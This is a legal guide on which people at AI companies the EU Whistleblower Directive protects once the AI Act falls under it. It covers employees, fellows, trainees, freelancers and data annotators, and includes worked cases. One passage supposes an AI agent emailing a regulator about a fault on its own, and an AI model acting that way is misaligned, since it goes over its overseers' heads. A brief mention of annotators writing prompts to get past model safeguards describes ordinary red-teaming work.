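# Who Is Protected by the EU Whistleblower Directive at AI Companies

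## The Directive, the AI Act and what protection means

The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through their work. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules the Directive covers, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. The Directive originally covered areas such as public procurement, money laundering and product safety. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. An employee of an AI developer who reports such a breach can therefore claim legal protection if the company punishes them, provided that they are among the people the Directive covers and that the law of an EU country applies to their case.

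Each of the 27 EU member states has to write a directive's requirements into national law, a step called transposition, whereas an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly across the Union. An engineer in Munich therefore relies on a German statute, which may give more protection than the Directive requires but not less. National law must forbid retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a withheld promotion, a bad reference, the early end of a freelance contract and blacklisting across an industry. In court, the person has to show only that they reported and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever imposed it has to prove that they had duly justified grounds. National law must also provide full compensation and access to interim relief, meaning a temporary order while the case runs. No employment contract, company policy or arbitration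 clause can waive these rights.

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 17 December 2021, and several missed the deadline. All of them had passed a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They add that a 2024 European Commission report found that several of those laws needed improvement, including in their measures against retaliation.

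### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive does not protect reports about just any wrongdoing. Article 2 confines it to listed fields of EU law, and for most of those fields an annex names the individual acts. Article 87 of the AI Act makes the connection in a single sentence: the Directive applies to the reporting of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who report them. ("Infringement" is the AI Act's word for what the Directive calls a breach.)

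Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the Act from 27 July. It did not delay the whistleblower rule or move the general date, although news coverage often described it as a delay of the AI Act. Its amendments go straight from Article 77 to Article 95, and the consolidated text at ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act* still carries the one-sentence Article 87. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

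That postponement affects what people can usefully report. If someone warns in 2026 that their company's recruitment system lacks the risk management the Act will require, that duty does not yet bind the company. The report might still qualify, because the Directive covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", but the case for protection is weaker. But the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

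Before August 2026, a person with a concern about AI had to find another EU rule that the company was breaking. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security as fields where protection could already apply. For example, a developer may break data protection law by training a model on personal data without a legal basis, or network security rules by storing users' conversations on a badly secured server. These routes remain open, and the same facts can breach both an older rule and the AI Act.

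The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies, thought the gap was smaller. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive had always covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. The Commission said protection would "only extend" to reports about the Act from 2 August 2026, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. AIWI's argument is incomplete because the Directive's Article 2 ties the product safety field to the acts listed in the annex, and the AI Act isn't on that list merely because it deals with product safety. The disagreement now concerns only people who reported before that date in August 2026.

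### Foreign companies and reportable breaches

Many of the best-known AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, but the AI Act still binds them. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is in the Union or not. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on that market under its own name. So a company in San Francisco that offers its model to customers in France has duties under the Act even if it developed the model entirely in California.

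The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can enforce those duties. Its powers date from the same day as Article 87. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A report from inside a foreign company can therefore lead to enforcement. The person who sent it may still lack protection, because the Act's application to a company does not by itself bring the company's staff under a European employment law.

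Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a reportable breach. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the AI Act, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. An accompanying recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and suggests securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). If a security engineer finds that hundreds of staff accounts can download the weights of the company's flagship model and that nobody logs the downloads, the engineer has information about a likely breach of Article 55, even if nobody has stolen the weights.

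The Omnibus has since added a prohibition to the Act. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that foreseeably produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An employee who knows that a company has announced such safeguards but not implemented them can also report this.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The doubt arises because the Act's duties for general-purpose models attach to placing a model on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A researcher worried about an unreleased system that already writes much of the company's code may therefore be describing a serious danger that is not a breach. The older fields, such as network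 security, could cover some of these cases, depending on the facts.

### The conditions a report has to meet

Article 6 of the Directive sets two conditions for protection. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and fell within the Directive's scope. They must also have reported it inside the company, to an authority or, in limited cases, to the public.

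Having reasonable grounds requires much less than proof. A person can report reasonable suspicions, as well as information about attempts to conceal a breach. If the security engineer is wrong because another team had installed a control she could not see, she is still protected as long as her mistake was reasonable. Someone who knowingly reports false information is not protected and faces penalties under national law. Under Article 6, protection does not depend on a person's motive for reporting.

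For people at AI companies, scope is probably the harder half of the condition to meet. Much of what worries them, such as the company moving too fast, cutting its safety team or dropping a public promise, is not obviously a breach. Such facts can still point to one. If the cuts mean that nobody evaluates a model for systemic risks any more, for instance, the company may be failing in another of its duties under Article 55. But a report that states only the general worry gives a court little to connect to an EU rule. AIWI advises insiders to get to know the Act and talk to a lawyer before they report, which seems right.

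An internal report goes to the company's own reporting channel. Private companies with 50 or more workers must have one, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An external report goes to a public authority. Governments must encourage people to use the internal channel first if it can deal with the breach and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 lets anyone go directly to an authority, including an employee whose internal report would go to the executive who caused the problem.

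Public disclosure, such as a newspaper interview or a social media post, has stricter rules. Under Article 15, a person is protected if they first reported externally, with or without an earlier internal report, and no appropriate action followed in time (normally three months, or six in justified cases). An unanswered internal report is not enough, though Koivula and Koch describe the rule a little generously, as if it were. A person may go public at once only with reasonable grounds to believe either that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that an external report would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so a bad enough security hole might meet the danger test, but an employee who relies on that is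 still risking their job on how a national judge reads "imminent or manifest".

Article 21 addresses the common fear of violating a confidentiality agreement. A person who reports in line with the Directive does not violate such an agreement, and is not liable for revealing trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. That would cover the access records that show the security hole, but attaching the entire code base would be much harder to justify. The Directive also does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

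Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency, such as the AI Office, qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who make an external report. This matters for AI because the Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, but the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's tool, and what using it does not settle

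The AI Office opened an online channel for such reports, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, in late November 2025. The European Commission invites reports from people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and the AI Office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning their names. The AI Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days, telling the person within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the report, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

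For its first eight months, the tool offered little beyond confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning at the launch that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation. That changed in August 2026. Confidentiality still has a different basis at the AI Office than at national authorities. The Directive requires member states to keep a reporting person's identity secret, while the AI Office, according to AIWI, adopted the same standard voluntarily. AIWI views the arrangement favourably, but it gave some input on the channel's policies and acknowledges that it cannot verify how they work in practice.

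People without a professional connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints from any person or organisation. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, mentions consumers and public interest organisations among its possible users. Complainants have to give their names, and the form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so it can't be used to report poor security around a general-purpose model. An employee who sends an eligible complaint through it by mistake loses their anonymity but probably not their protection, since Article 6(4) depends on reporting to an EU body, whichever form the person used.

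Permission to send a report to the AI Office is separate from legal protection against retaliation, though people often confuse the two. The AI Office accepts reports from a wide range of people. If an employer retaliates, a court decides under national law whether the person is protected, perhaps long after the AI Office has closed the file, so an acknowledgement from the secure inbox does not guarantee protection. AIWI gives the example of an employee based in California, who can use the tool but does not gain EU protection against retaliation by doing so. An engineer in Paris who has never heard of the tool can have the Directive's full protection if she reports a reasonable suspicion through her company's internal channel.

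If an employer identifies the person who sent an anonymous report, Article 6(3) gives that person the same protection, on the same conditions, as someone who signed their name. A person the Directive does not cover has no such protection under EU law and must rely on staying anonymous.

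## The basic test and how employees meet it

A court that hears a retaliation claim first has to decide whether the Directive covers the person who reported. Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers people who work in the private or public sector and who acquired information on breaches in a work-related context. Article 5 defines these terms, and its definitions come down to four questions:

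1. Is the reporter a natural person?
2. Did they acquire the information through their work?
3. Could they suffer work-related retaliation for reporting it?
4. Does the breach concern the organisation they work for, or one they deal with through their work?

The answer to all four questions has to be yes. It nearly always is for an ordinary employee of an AI company, so the questions matter more for people with looser ties to the company, such as a research fellow on a stipend. Some of the answers depend on the Directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before its first article. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

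### The four questions

A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or an association. A nonprofit that publishes a report about an AI lab is not a reporting person, though an individual who supplied the information may be. An AI model isn't one either. Companies use AI agents to review code and monitor their systems, and an agent could email a regulator about a fault in the logs. The AI Office might find the email useful, but the model has no rights under the Directive, and a company that switches it off has not retaliated against a reporting person. The Directive can cover an engineer who passes the agent's output to the AI Office, because she is a human being with information from work.

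The case is harder if the company fires the engineer because it wrongly believes she told the agent to send the email. Article 5(11) defines retaliation in terms of detriment to "the reporting person", and she has reported nothing, so she would have a weak claim under the Directive and would probably have to rely on ordinary dismissal law.

Recital 37 of the directive includes people who are not EU citizens, which matters in an industry that recruits worldwide. An Indian engineer who works in Paris on a visa is subject to the same four-question test as her French colleagues, although she may also lose the right to stay if she loses her job.

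Article 5(9) covers information that people acquire through current or past work activities, "irrespective of the nature of those activities", so the information doesn't have to relate to their own tasks. A recruiter who opens a shared folder and finds that the company has falsified a model's safety documentation has learned of it through her work, just as the engineer who wrote the documentation has. But if her cousin at another lab tells her over dinner about falsified documents there, she hasn't learned of them through her work.

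NEIWA (2026), the network of European integrity and whistleblowing authorities, pointed out this limit in its submission to the European Commission's review of the Directive. Some of its members warned that authorities may disregard reports from people who learned the facts outside their professional context, and recommended covering anyone who has information about a violation. Under the current text, the recruiter can pass on her cousin's story, but the Directive does not protect her for doing so, although it would protect her cousin for reporting it.

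Recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public, even if a person hears them at work. A colleague's first-hand account of how a manager told her to backdate a safety test can create a reasonable suspicion. A general belief in the office that "the tests are fake" is probably not enough unless the person has other information to support it.

The definition of a work-related context also requires that the person could suffer retaliation within it. Recital 36 bases the need for special protection on people's economic vulnerability to whoever they depend on for work. Ordinary complainants and "citizen bystanders" are not in that position. A subscriber who complains that a chatbot breaks the AI Act's transparency rules might lose her account, but she does not depend on the company for work.

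Article 5(9) requires only that a person "could" suffer retaliation, so the Directive covers people who have not been threatened. Employees meet this part of the test easily because their employer controls their job. Economic vulnerability is the reason for the rule, but the article does not require it, and recital 40 extends protection to people who do not depend on the work economically at all. An early employee of an AI company who could live off her shares has the same protection as a colleague who needs the salary.

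Finally, Article 5(2) requires the breach to be in an organisation where the person works or has worked, or in another with which they are or were in contact through their work. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer visits the company that hosts its models and sees that visitors can walk up to the servers unescorted. He can report the hosting company under the Directive, even if his own employer has done nothing wrong. If he only reads on a forum that a rival lab has the same problem, he can't rely on the Directive when he reports the rival, even if he has the expertise to judge the claim.

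Some cases are less clear. AI labs routinely test each other's public models, and a researcher may discover through such a test that a competitor is breaking the AI Act. She acquired the information at work, but she dealt with the competitor's product rather than with the competitor. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether testing the product counts as contact with the other organisation.

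### The open list

Article 4(1) lists workers, the self-employed, shareholders, members of management bodies, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. The words "including, at least" introduce the list. "Including" means that these categories are examples of people who acquire information in a work-related context, and "at least" means that national law must cover all of them and may cover more. A person who passes the four questions therefore does not need to fit one of the categories.

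Recital 37 supports this reading. Under it, protection should cover the "broadest possible range" of people with privileged access to information through their work, and member states should consider all relevant circumstances, not merely the nature of the relationship. For example, a foundation might pay a researcher to spend six months at an AI lab, where she has a desk, a badge and access to unreleased models. Even if her legal status is unclear, she has inside information and the lab can damage her career.

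In practice, an open list offers less security than a named category. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Conformity Check*, the European Commission's 2024 report on the national laws found that some member states had left out even categories that the Directive names, such as volunteers, contractors or suppliers. A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so someone whom national law omits would have to persuade a judge to interpret that law in line with the Directive, which is possible only if the law's wording leaves room. The researcher funded by the foundation should therefore argue first that she belongs to a named category, and use the open list as a fallback.

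The worker category is the safest to be in. Article 8(2) also requires a company to open its internal reporting channel to its workers. The company may choose whether to open it to the self-employed, shareholders, trainees who are not workers, and former staff, all of whom can still report to an authority.

### Who counts as a worker

For its definition of a worker, the Directive refers to Article 45(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which guarantees workers free movement between member states. The treaty does not define the word. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did so in *Lawrie-Blum* (case 66/85) in 1986. Deborah Lawrie-Blum, a British woman with a teaching degree from Freiburg, wanted to do the paid practical training that Germany required of future schoolteachers, and the authorities turned her down. Germany argued that the trainees were not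 workers. The Court disagreed and set out three elements, which recital 38 repeats almost word for word. A worker

- performs services for a certain period of time,
- does so for and under the direction of another person, and
- receives remuneration in return.

The work must also be "effective and genuine", which excludes activity on so small a scale that it is purely marginal. This test is easy to meet. A European Commission summary of the case law includes as workers part-time employees who earn less than the minimum guaranteed in their sector, and trainees with low productivity, few hours and limited pay. The summary adds that a person's motives for seeking a job in another member state don't matter if the work is genuine. By the same reasoning, someone who joins an AI company to look for proof that it is breaking the law is probably still a worker if she does the job.

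The Whistleblower Directive adopts this definition but not the rest of free movement law. Free movement rights normally require an EU citizen to have crossed a border between member states. A Dubliner who has only worked in Dublin can't invoke those rights against Ireland, but he is a worker under the Directive, and so is an American colleague in the same office.

The name that national law or the contract gives the relationship does not settle whether someone is a worker. In *Allonby v Accrington and Rossendale College for Education and Employment* (2004), a case about the treaty rule on equal pay, the European Court of Justice held that national legislation cannot define the term "worker" and that courts must not interpret it restrictively. Komendová and Horecký (2021), in *The Notion of “Worker” for the Purpose of EU Social Policy*, trace how far the Court has taken this. In *Matzak* (2018),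 a Working Time Directive case, it treated a Belgian volunteer firefighter as a worker. National law called him a volunteer and denied him the status of the professional staff, but he took orders from the fire service and it paid him for his hours. Menegatti, in *EU Labour Law beyond the Employment Contract*, describes the resulting concept as broader than the "employee" of national law. So if an AI company calls someone a "member of the research community" but assigns her tasks and pays her every month, the label will do little to show that she is not a worker.

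Applying these cases to whistleblowers is complicated because the Court considers the purpose of the act it is interpreting. Komendová and Horecký point out that a board member might be a worker under maternity leave rules but not under rules on an employer's insolvency. *Lawrie-Blum* is the strongest authority here because it concerned the free movement article itself, then numbered differently. Cases on working time or redundancies apply the same three elements to other problems, so a lawyer would cite them as strong analogies.

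### A doctoral researcher, a director and a trainee

Two cases are especially useful for research organisations. *Raccanelli* (C-94/07), decided in 2008, concerned an Italian doctoral researcher at one of Germany's Max Planck Institutes. *Researchers* (2008), a post on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat, describes the institutes' two schemes for junior researchers. Those with an employment contract had to work for the institute and could use its facilities for their theses only outside working hours. Those with a grant contract had no duty to work for the institute, could spend all their time on the thesis, and paid neither income tax nor social security contributions. Raccanelli argued that he was really an employee and that the institute had discriminated against him.

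The Court was interpreting the free movement article, then Article 39 of the EC Treaty, along with Article 7 of Regulation 1612/68 on equal treatment of workers from other member states. It held that a doctoral researcher on such a grant is a worker only if he works for a certain time under the institute's direction and is paid in return for that work. It left the German court to determine whether he met these conditions. The decision does not settle whether doctoral students in general are workers, because two people with identical grants may work in different ways.

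In *Ender Balkaya v Kiesel Abbruch- und Recycling Technik GmbH* (C-229/14, 2015), the European Court of Justice interpreted Directive 98/59 on collective redundancies. A German demolition and recycling company had closed one of its sites and dismissed staff without notifying the employment agency. German law required notification only at establishments with more than 20 workers, so the outcome could depend on whether a director and a trainee counted toward that threshold. German law excluded directors from the count.

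The Court held that both the director and the trainee were workers. As Komendová and Horecký explain, the shareholders' meeting had appointed the director, could remove him at any time against his will, and supervised how he did the job. He was paid and owned no shares in the company. The trainee was learning to be an office assistant, and the public employment office paid her entire remuneration, but she did real work in the company. The Court ruled that neither the source of her pay nor the legal form of her training under national law made a difference.

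This changes little for a director at an AI company, since Article 4(1) lists members of management bodies separately. The ruling on the trainee is more useful, because much AI safety research is funded by foundations and governments. A lab can't argue that someone who works in its offices, on tasks it sets, is not a worker merely because a third party pays her.

### Temporary staff, trainees and fellows at AI labs

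According to Recital 38, standard protection against unfair treatment is often hard to apply to part-time, fixed-term and temporary agency workers. A fixed-term employee can lose her job without being dismissed, so the list of retaliatory acts in Article 19 includes failing to renew a temporary contract and refusing to make it permanent where the worker legitimately expected that.

An agency worker can report a breach at the organisation where he is placed, because he is in contact with it through his work for the agency. For example, a technician sent by a temporary agency to an AI lab's server room can report finding disks with users' conversations in an unlocked cupboard. The lab might retaliate by asking the agency for someone else. That request would occur in a work-related context and harm him, and Article 5(11) covers both direct and indirect retaliation.

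A paid trainee who does real work will usually be a worker, as Lawrie-Blum was. An unpaid trainee does not meet the remuneration requirement, but Article 4(1)(c) separately covers "paid or unpaid trainees". A student labelling test results unpaid at a start-up over the summer can therefore report a breach under the Directive. The start-up has few ways to punish her, but recital 40 mentions ending the traineeship, giving a negative reference and damaging her career prospects.

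Doctoral students at AI labs vary more. If a company employs a student for three years under a joint programme with a university, she is a worker at the company. If she lives on a university grant and visits the lab one day a week to use its computers for her own thesis, she looks more like the Max Planck grant holders, at least if nobody at the lab directs her. A student whose supervisor works part-time at the lab and gives her tasks from its research programme falls between the two. A court would ask who sets her deadlines and what happens if she refuses a task.

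Paid research fellows raise the same issues. A typical fellowship at an AI lab might last six months, with a stipend and a mentor from the permanent staff. That is long enough, so the dispute will be about direction and pay. If the mentor chooses the project, reviews the work every week and can end the fellowship when the results disappoint, the fellow works under direction and the stipend resembles a wage. If she picks her own topic and keeps the stipend whatever she produces, the lab could argue that it is supporting her research, not buying her services. She would then do better to rely on the Directive's open list of protected people, or on being a trainee if the programme is meant to train people. Whichever route she uses, the lab controls her access and her references, so it would be hard to argue that she could not suffer retaliation.

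### Staff whose job is to find problems

AI companies employ people to find problems. Security engineers look for ways a model could be stolen, safety researchers test whether it will help someone make a weapon, and compliance officers check whether the company follows the AI Act. An employer might argue that these employees are just doing their jobs when they report a problem, and so are not whistleblowers.

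The Directive has no exception for information that a person was looking for on the employer's instructions, and none of the definitions in Article 5 excludes it. Recital 62 adds that protection should extend to people whom EU or national law requires to report to the authorities, "for instance as part of their job duties". That sentence does not directly cover a safety researcher whose contract only requires her to report her findings to management. But it would be odd for her to lose protection because her employer required the report, when people who are required by law to report keep theirs.

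The main difficulty for these staff is how they report. A security engineer may send her manager a list of weaknesses every Friday. Each list is internal reporting in the broad sense of Article 5(4), because it communicates information within the company. But Article 6 protects people who report internally "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the company's reporting channels and procedures. An employer could therefore argue that the Friday list was routine work and never went through the channel. If the engineer thinks that one of the weaknesses is a breach and that her manager is ignoring it, she would be wise to report it again through the formal channel or to an authority, and to state which rule she believes the company is breaking.

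National laws can make this worse. The Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) announces a study of all 27 national laws. The study found loopholes that are not in the Directive. They restrict when and to whom people can report, particularly when reporting is part of their job, which the organisation calls "duty speech".

NEIWA notes that staff who receive other people's reports have no specific protection, although they may face retaliation for handling those reports independently. For example, a company might remove a compliance officer from her post after she investigates a colleague's report about falsified tests and concludes that it is correct. She can claim protection as a reporting person if she has reported the breach herself. If she has only investigated it, her position is less certain, and she may have to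 argue that her findings were themselves a report.

Employers may also attack a whistleblower's motives. An engineer might report a breach because the company passed him over for promotion, or because he thinks nobody should build advanced AI. Recital 32 confirms that neither motive removes his protection. Motives matter indirectly at most, for instance if messages show that he made up the facts to hurt the company.

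The Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* notes that the Commission's 2024 assessment found member states that made protection depend on the whistleblower's motive, contrary to the Directive. In those countries, an engineer who has accurate evidence but also a grudge against the company needs a lawyer before reporting.

### Companies with fewer than 50 workers

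Article 8(3) requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and many AI start-ups are smaller than that. Their staff have the same protection as anyone else, because the threshold applies only to that duty and is not part of the definition of a reporting person. Recital 51 confirms that people at a company with no internal channel can report to the authorities and be protected by the Directive.

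Companies subject to certain EU acts, chiefly on financial services and money laundering, need a reporting channel whatever their size, so a ten-person firm that sells AI-driven investment management may have to set one up. Member states can extend the duty to other small companies after a risk assessment. Companies with 50 to 249 workers need a channel but may share the resources for receiving and investigating reports.

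The Directive does not specify how to count workers toward the threshold of 50, and national law may add its own rules. If a court followed *Balkaya*, it would count more people than appear on the company's payroll. A start-up with 48 employees, a trainee on a public grant and a managing director whom the shareholders can remove would have 50 workers and would need an internal reporting channel.

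The 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity. Large American AI companies often work in Europe through subsidiaries, and a 30-person subsidiary in Dublin falls below the threshold even if its parent employs thousands. Recital 55 envisages companies receiving reports from workers at their subsidiaries and affiliates, so the Dublin staff may still have access to a reporting channel run by the group.

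An employee without an internal channel might tell the founder. That is often sensible, but it is uncertain whether it counts as reporting in accordance with Article 7, for the same reason as the Friday list. A report to the competent authority, or to the AI Office if the matter is within its remit, gives firmer protection. But the Government Accountability Project found that some countries deny protection to people who do not report internally first, although the Directive lets them choose. According to NEIWA, some states also do not protect people who go straight to the police or a prosecutor. An employee who discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights might call the police first, so she should also report through the designated channel.

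Anonymity is also little help in a small company. If only three people have access to the training logs and the AI Office asks about them, the founder will quickly work out who wrote to the office.

### A worked example: a safety researcher in Dublin

Suppose the Irish subsidiary of an American AI developer employs a safety researcher in Dublin on a twelve-month contract. The subsidiary has 35 workers and no internal channel. The researcher tests whether the company's most advanced model gives dangerous help with biology. While setting up a test in August 2026, she finds the same security hole as the engineer in the earlier example: hundreds of accounts, including hers, can download the model's weights, and nobody logs the downloads. She emails her manager, who does not reply. In September she reports the problem to the AI Office. In November the company tells her it will not renew her contract,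 citing budget cuts.

She is a natural person, and she communicated the information even if she had an AI model draft the report. She acquired the information through her work. Security is not part of her job, but Article 5(9) does not require it to be. The company could easily retaliate against her by letting her fixed-term contract run out.

The answer to the question about the organisation is also yes, even if the weights sit on the American parent's servers and her employer is the Irish subsidiary. The Directive does not define "organisation". If the word covers the whole group, the breach is in the organisation where she works. If it covers only the subsidiary, the parent is another organisation with which she is in contact through her work, since she tests its model every day.

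She is also clearly a worker, because she performs services for twelve months under a manager's direction for a salary. The company might produce messages in which she complains that it refused her a permanent post. These may explain why she was angry, but they do not affect her protection if she had reasonable grounds for what she reported. She may be wrong to think that the model has systemic risk, in which case Article 55 of the AI Act does not apply to it. But if the company advertises it as its most capable model, her belief was probably reasonable, and she keeps her claim.

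The company now has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for not renewing her contract. Recital 44 leaves employers free to take decisions that a report did not prompt. The company will probably succeed if the minutes of a board meeting in July show that it had already decided to close her team, but probably not if it renewed every other contract in the team.

Her September report to the AI Office qualifies under Article 6(4), so it makes no difference whether her August email counted as an internal report. But if the company had ended her contract in late August, she would have had only the email, and she would have had to convince a court that writing to her manager was enough in a company with no reporting channel.

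## Contractors, data workers, evaluators and outside researchers

The safety researcher in Dublin worked for the company she reported, but many people who learn just as much about a model don't work for its developer. An AI developer may hire a freelancer to test its network, buy training data from an outsourcing firm, let an evaluation organisation examine a model before release, and sell access to businesses that build products on it. The Directive covers most of these people, but under different provisions, and their claims are weaker the less contact they have with the developer.

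### Freelancers and consultants

Article 4(1)(b) of the EU Whistleblower Directive covers "persons having self-employed status, within the meaning of Article 49 TFEU". A typical example is a security consultant whom a lab in Paris hires for a month to test its network. She chooses her own methods, invoices for the result and has other clients. If the lab instead sets her hours and assigns her tasks week after week, she is probably a worker whatever her contract says, and can also rely on Article 4(1)(a).

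Recital 39 says that contractors and freelancers can play a key role in exposing breaches and may be economically vulnerable. A company can't dismiss a freelancer, but it can stop giving her work. Article 19 therefore prohibits ending a contract for services early, as well as causing loss of business, blacklisting and damaging a person's reputation. If an AI lab cancels a consultant's contract a week after she reports a breach, the lab has to prove that it didn't do so because of her report.

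A freelancer has a harder case if the lab lets her contract expire and does not hire her again. Article 19 lists failure to renew a temporary employment contract, but does not list failure to renew a freelance contract. The list is not exhaustive, and she could argue that the lost work is a "loss of business". She would still have to show that she suffered a detriment, which is easier if the lab had hired her every spring for four years than if this was her first job there.

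The reference to Article 49 creates another problem, because that treaty article protects freedom of establishment, the right of nationals of one member state to set up a business in another. The European Parliament's *Freedom of establishment and freedom to provide services* distinguishes it from Article 56, which lets people offer services temporarily in other member states while staying in their own. Read literally, the Directive would therefore exclude a Brazilian consultant living in Lisbon, because she is not a national of a member state. It would also exclude a Polish consultant who advises the Paris lab from Warsaw, because he relies on Article 56, and a French consultant in Paris who has never crossed a border.

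A court would probably reject that reading. Article 4(1)(b) refers to self-employed *status*, which describes how a person works and does not require her to hold the right of establishment. Recital 37 makes nationality irrelevant. Article 4(1)(a) also defines workers by reference to a treaty article that gives rights to EU nationals, so the recital would have little effect if such references limited protection to those nationals. If a court did require EU nationality, the Brazilian consultant could still rely on the Directive's open list.

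National laws have partly removed the problem by accident. The European Commission's review of those laws, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), found that most member states had left out the references to Articles 45 and 49. The Commission criticised this because who counts as a worker or as self-employed then depends on national definitions. But the omission may help the Brazilian consultant, since the lab can't invoke a nationality condition if the statute simply protects "self-employed persons". It may hurt someone who does occasional paid work without registering a business, if national law requires registration.

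### Data workers and content moderators

AI developers outsource a lot of work to firms whose staff label images, rate a model's answers and remove illegal posts. Article 4(1)(d) covers "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers".

One such firm is Covalen in Dublin, which provides content moderation and AI training services for Meta. In April 2026 it announced about 720 potential redundancies, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. The Journal reported that more than 500 of the jobs were in AI annotation. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), the work includes checking AI outputs for illicit content and writing prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The dispute is about redundancy and severance, not retaliation for a report, but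 these workers could learn of a breach of the AI Act.

An annotator at a firm like Covalen might test a client's image generator in December 2026 and find that it readily produces realistic intimate images of real people, and that the client has ignored months of test results showing the same thing. She learned this through her work, and her employer could punish her for reporting it. The breach is at the client, but Article 5(2) also covers breaches at organisations with which a person is in contact through her work.

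She also fits two of the named categories. Article 4(1)(d) covers her because she works under the direction of a contractor, and Article 4(1)(a) covers her as a worker because it does not require a person to be employed by the organisation she reports. The overlap helps her in member states whose laws leave out contractors or suppliers. Article 4(1)(d) matters more to annotators without an employment relationship, such as those an online platform pays by the task. If the platform assigns the tasks, checks the results and can suspend people, they work under its supervision and direction. If they really choose their own work, they are probably self-employed. Many annotators live outside the EU, and whether any member state's law applies to them is a separate question.

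An AI company can't dismiss an annotator who works for an outsourcing firm, but it can ask the firm to take her off the project. Article 19's ban on retaliation is not limited to employers, and Article 21(5) places the burden of proof on whoever took the detrimental measure. The firm should not be able to defend itself just by saying that it followed its client's wishes. According to the European Commission, whoever took the measure has to prove that it was "not linked in any way to the reporting", and a client's request prompted by the report is such a link.

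Mass redundancies give an employer a better defence against a retaliation claim, because a whistleblower who loses her job along with every other annotator on a project will struggle to show that her report made a difference. However, WIRED's *‘We’re Just Getting the Crumbs Here’* reports that Covalen moved some of the affected staff into other roles. If a whistleblower was not moved and claimed retaliation, the firm would have to explain why it moved her colleagues but not her.

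The Covalen dispute also involves a six-month "cooldown period". The Communications Workers' Union says former staff can't apply to a competing Meta vendor during this period, according to *‘It’s Undignified’*, an April 2026 report in WIRED. Amine Mouhouvi, a data annotator who moved from France for the job, told WIRED that the clause was "virtually forcing me to be unemployed for six months".

This resembles the blacklisting that Article 19 prohibits, but a clause that applies to everyone is not retaliation, because it was not imposed in response to a report. It would be retaliation if the firm waived the clause for other staff but enforced it against a whistleblower because of her report. The clause also makes an unlawful dismissal more expensive for the employer, since full compensation should include the income the clause kept her from earning elsewhere.

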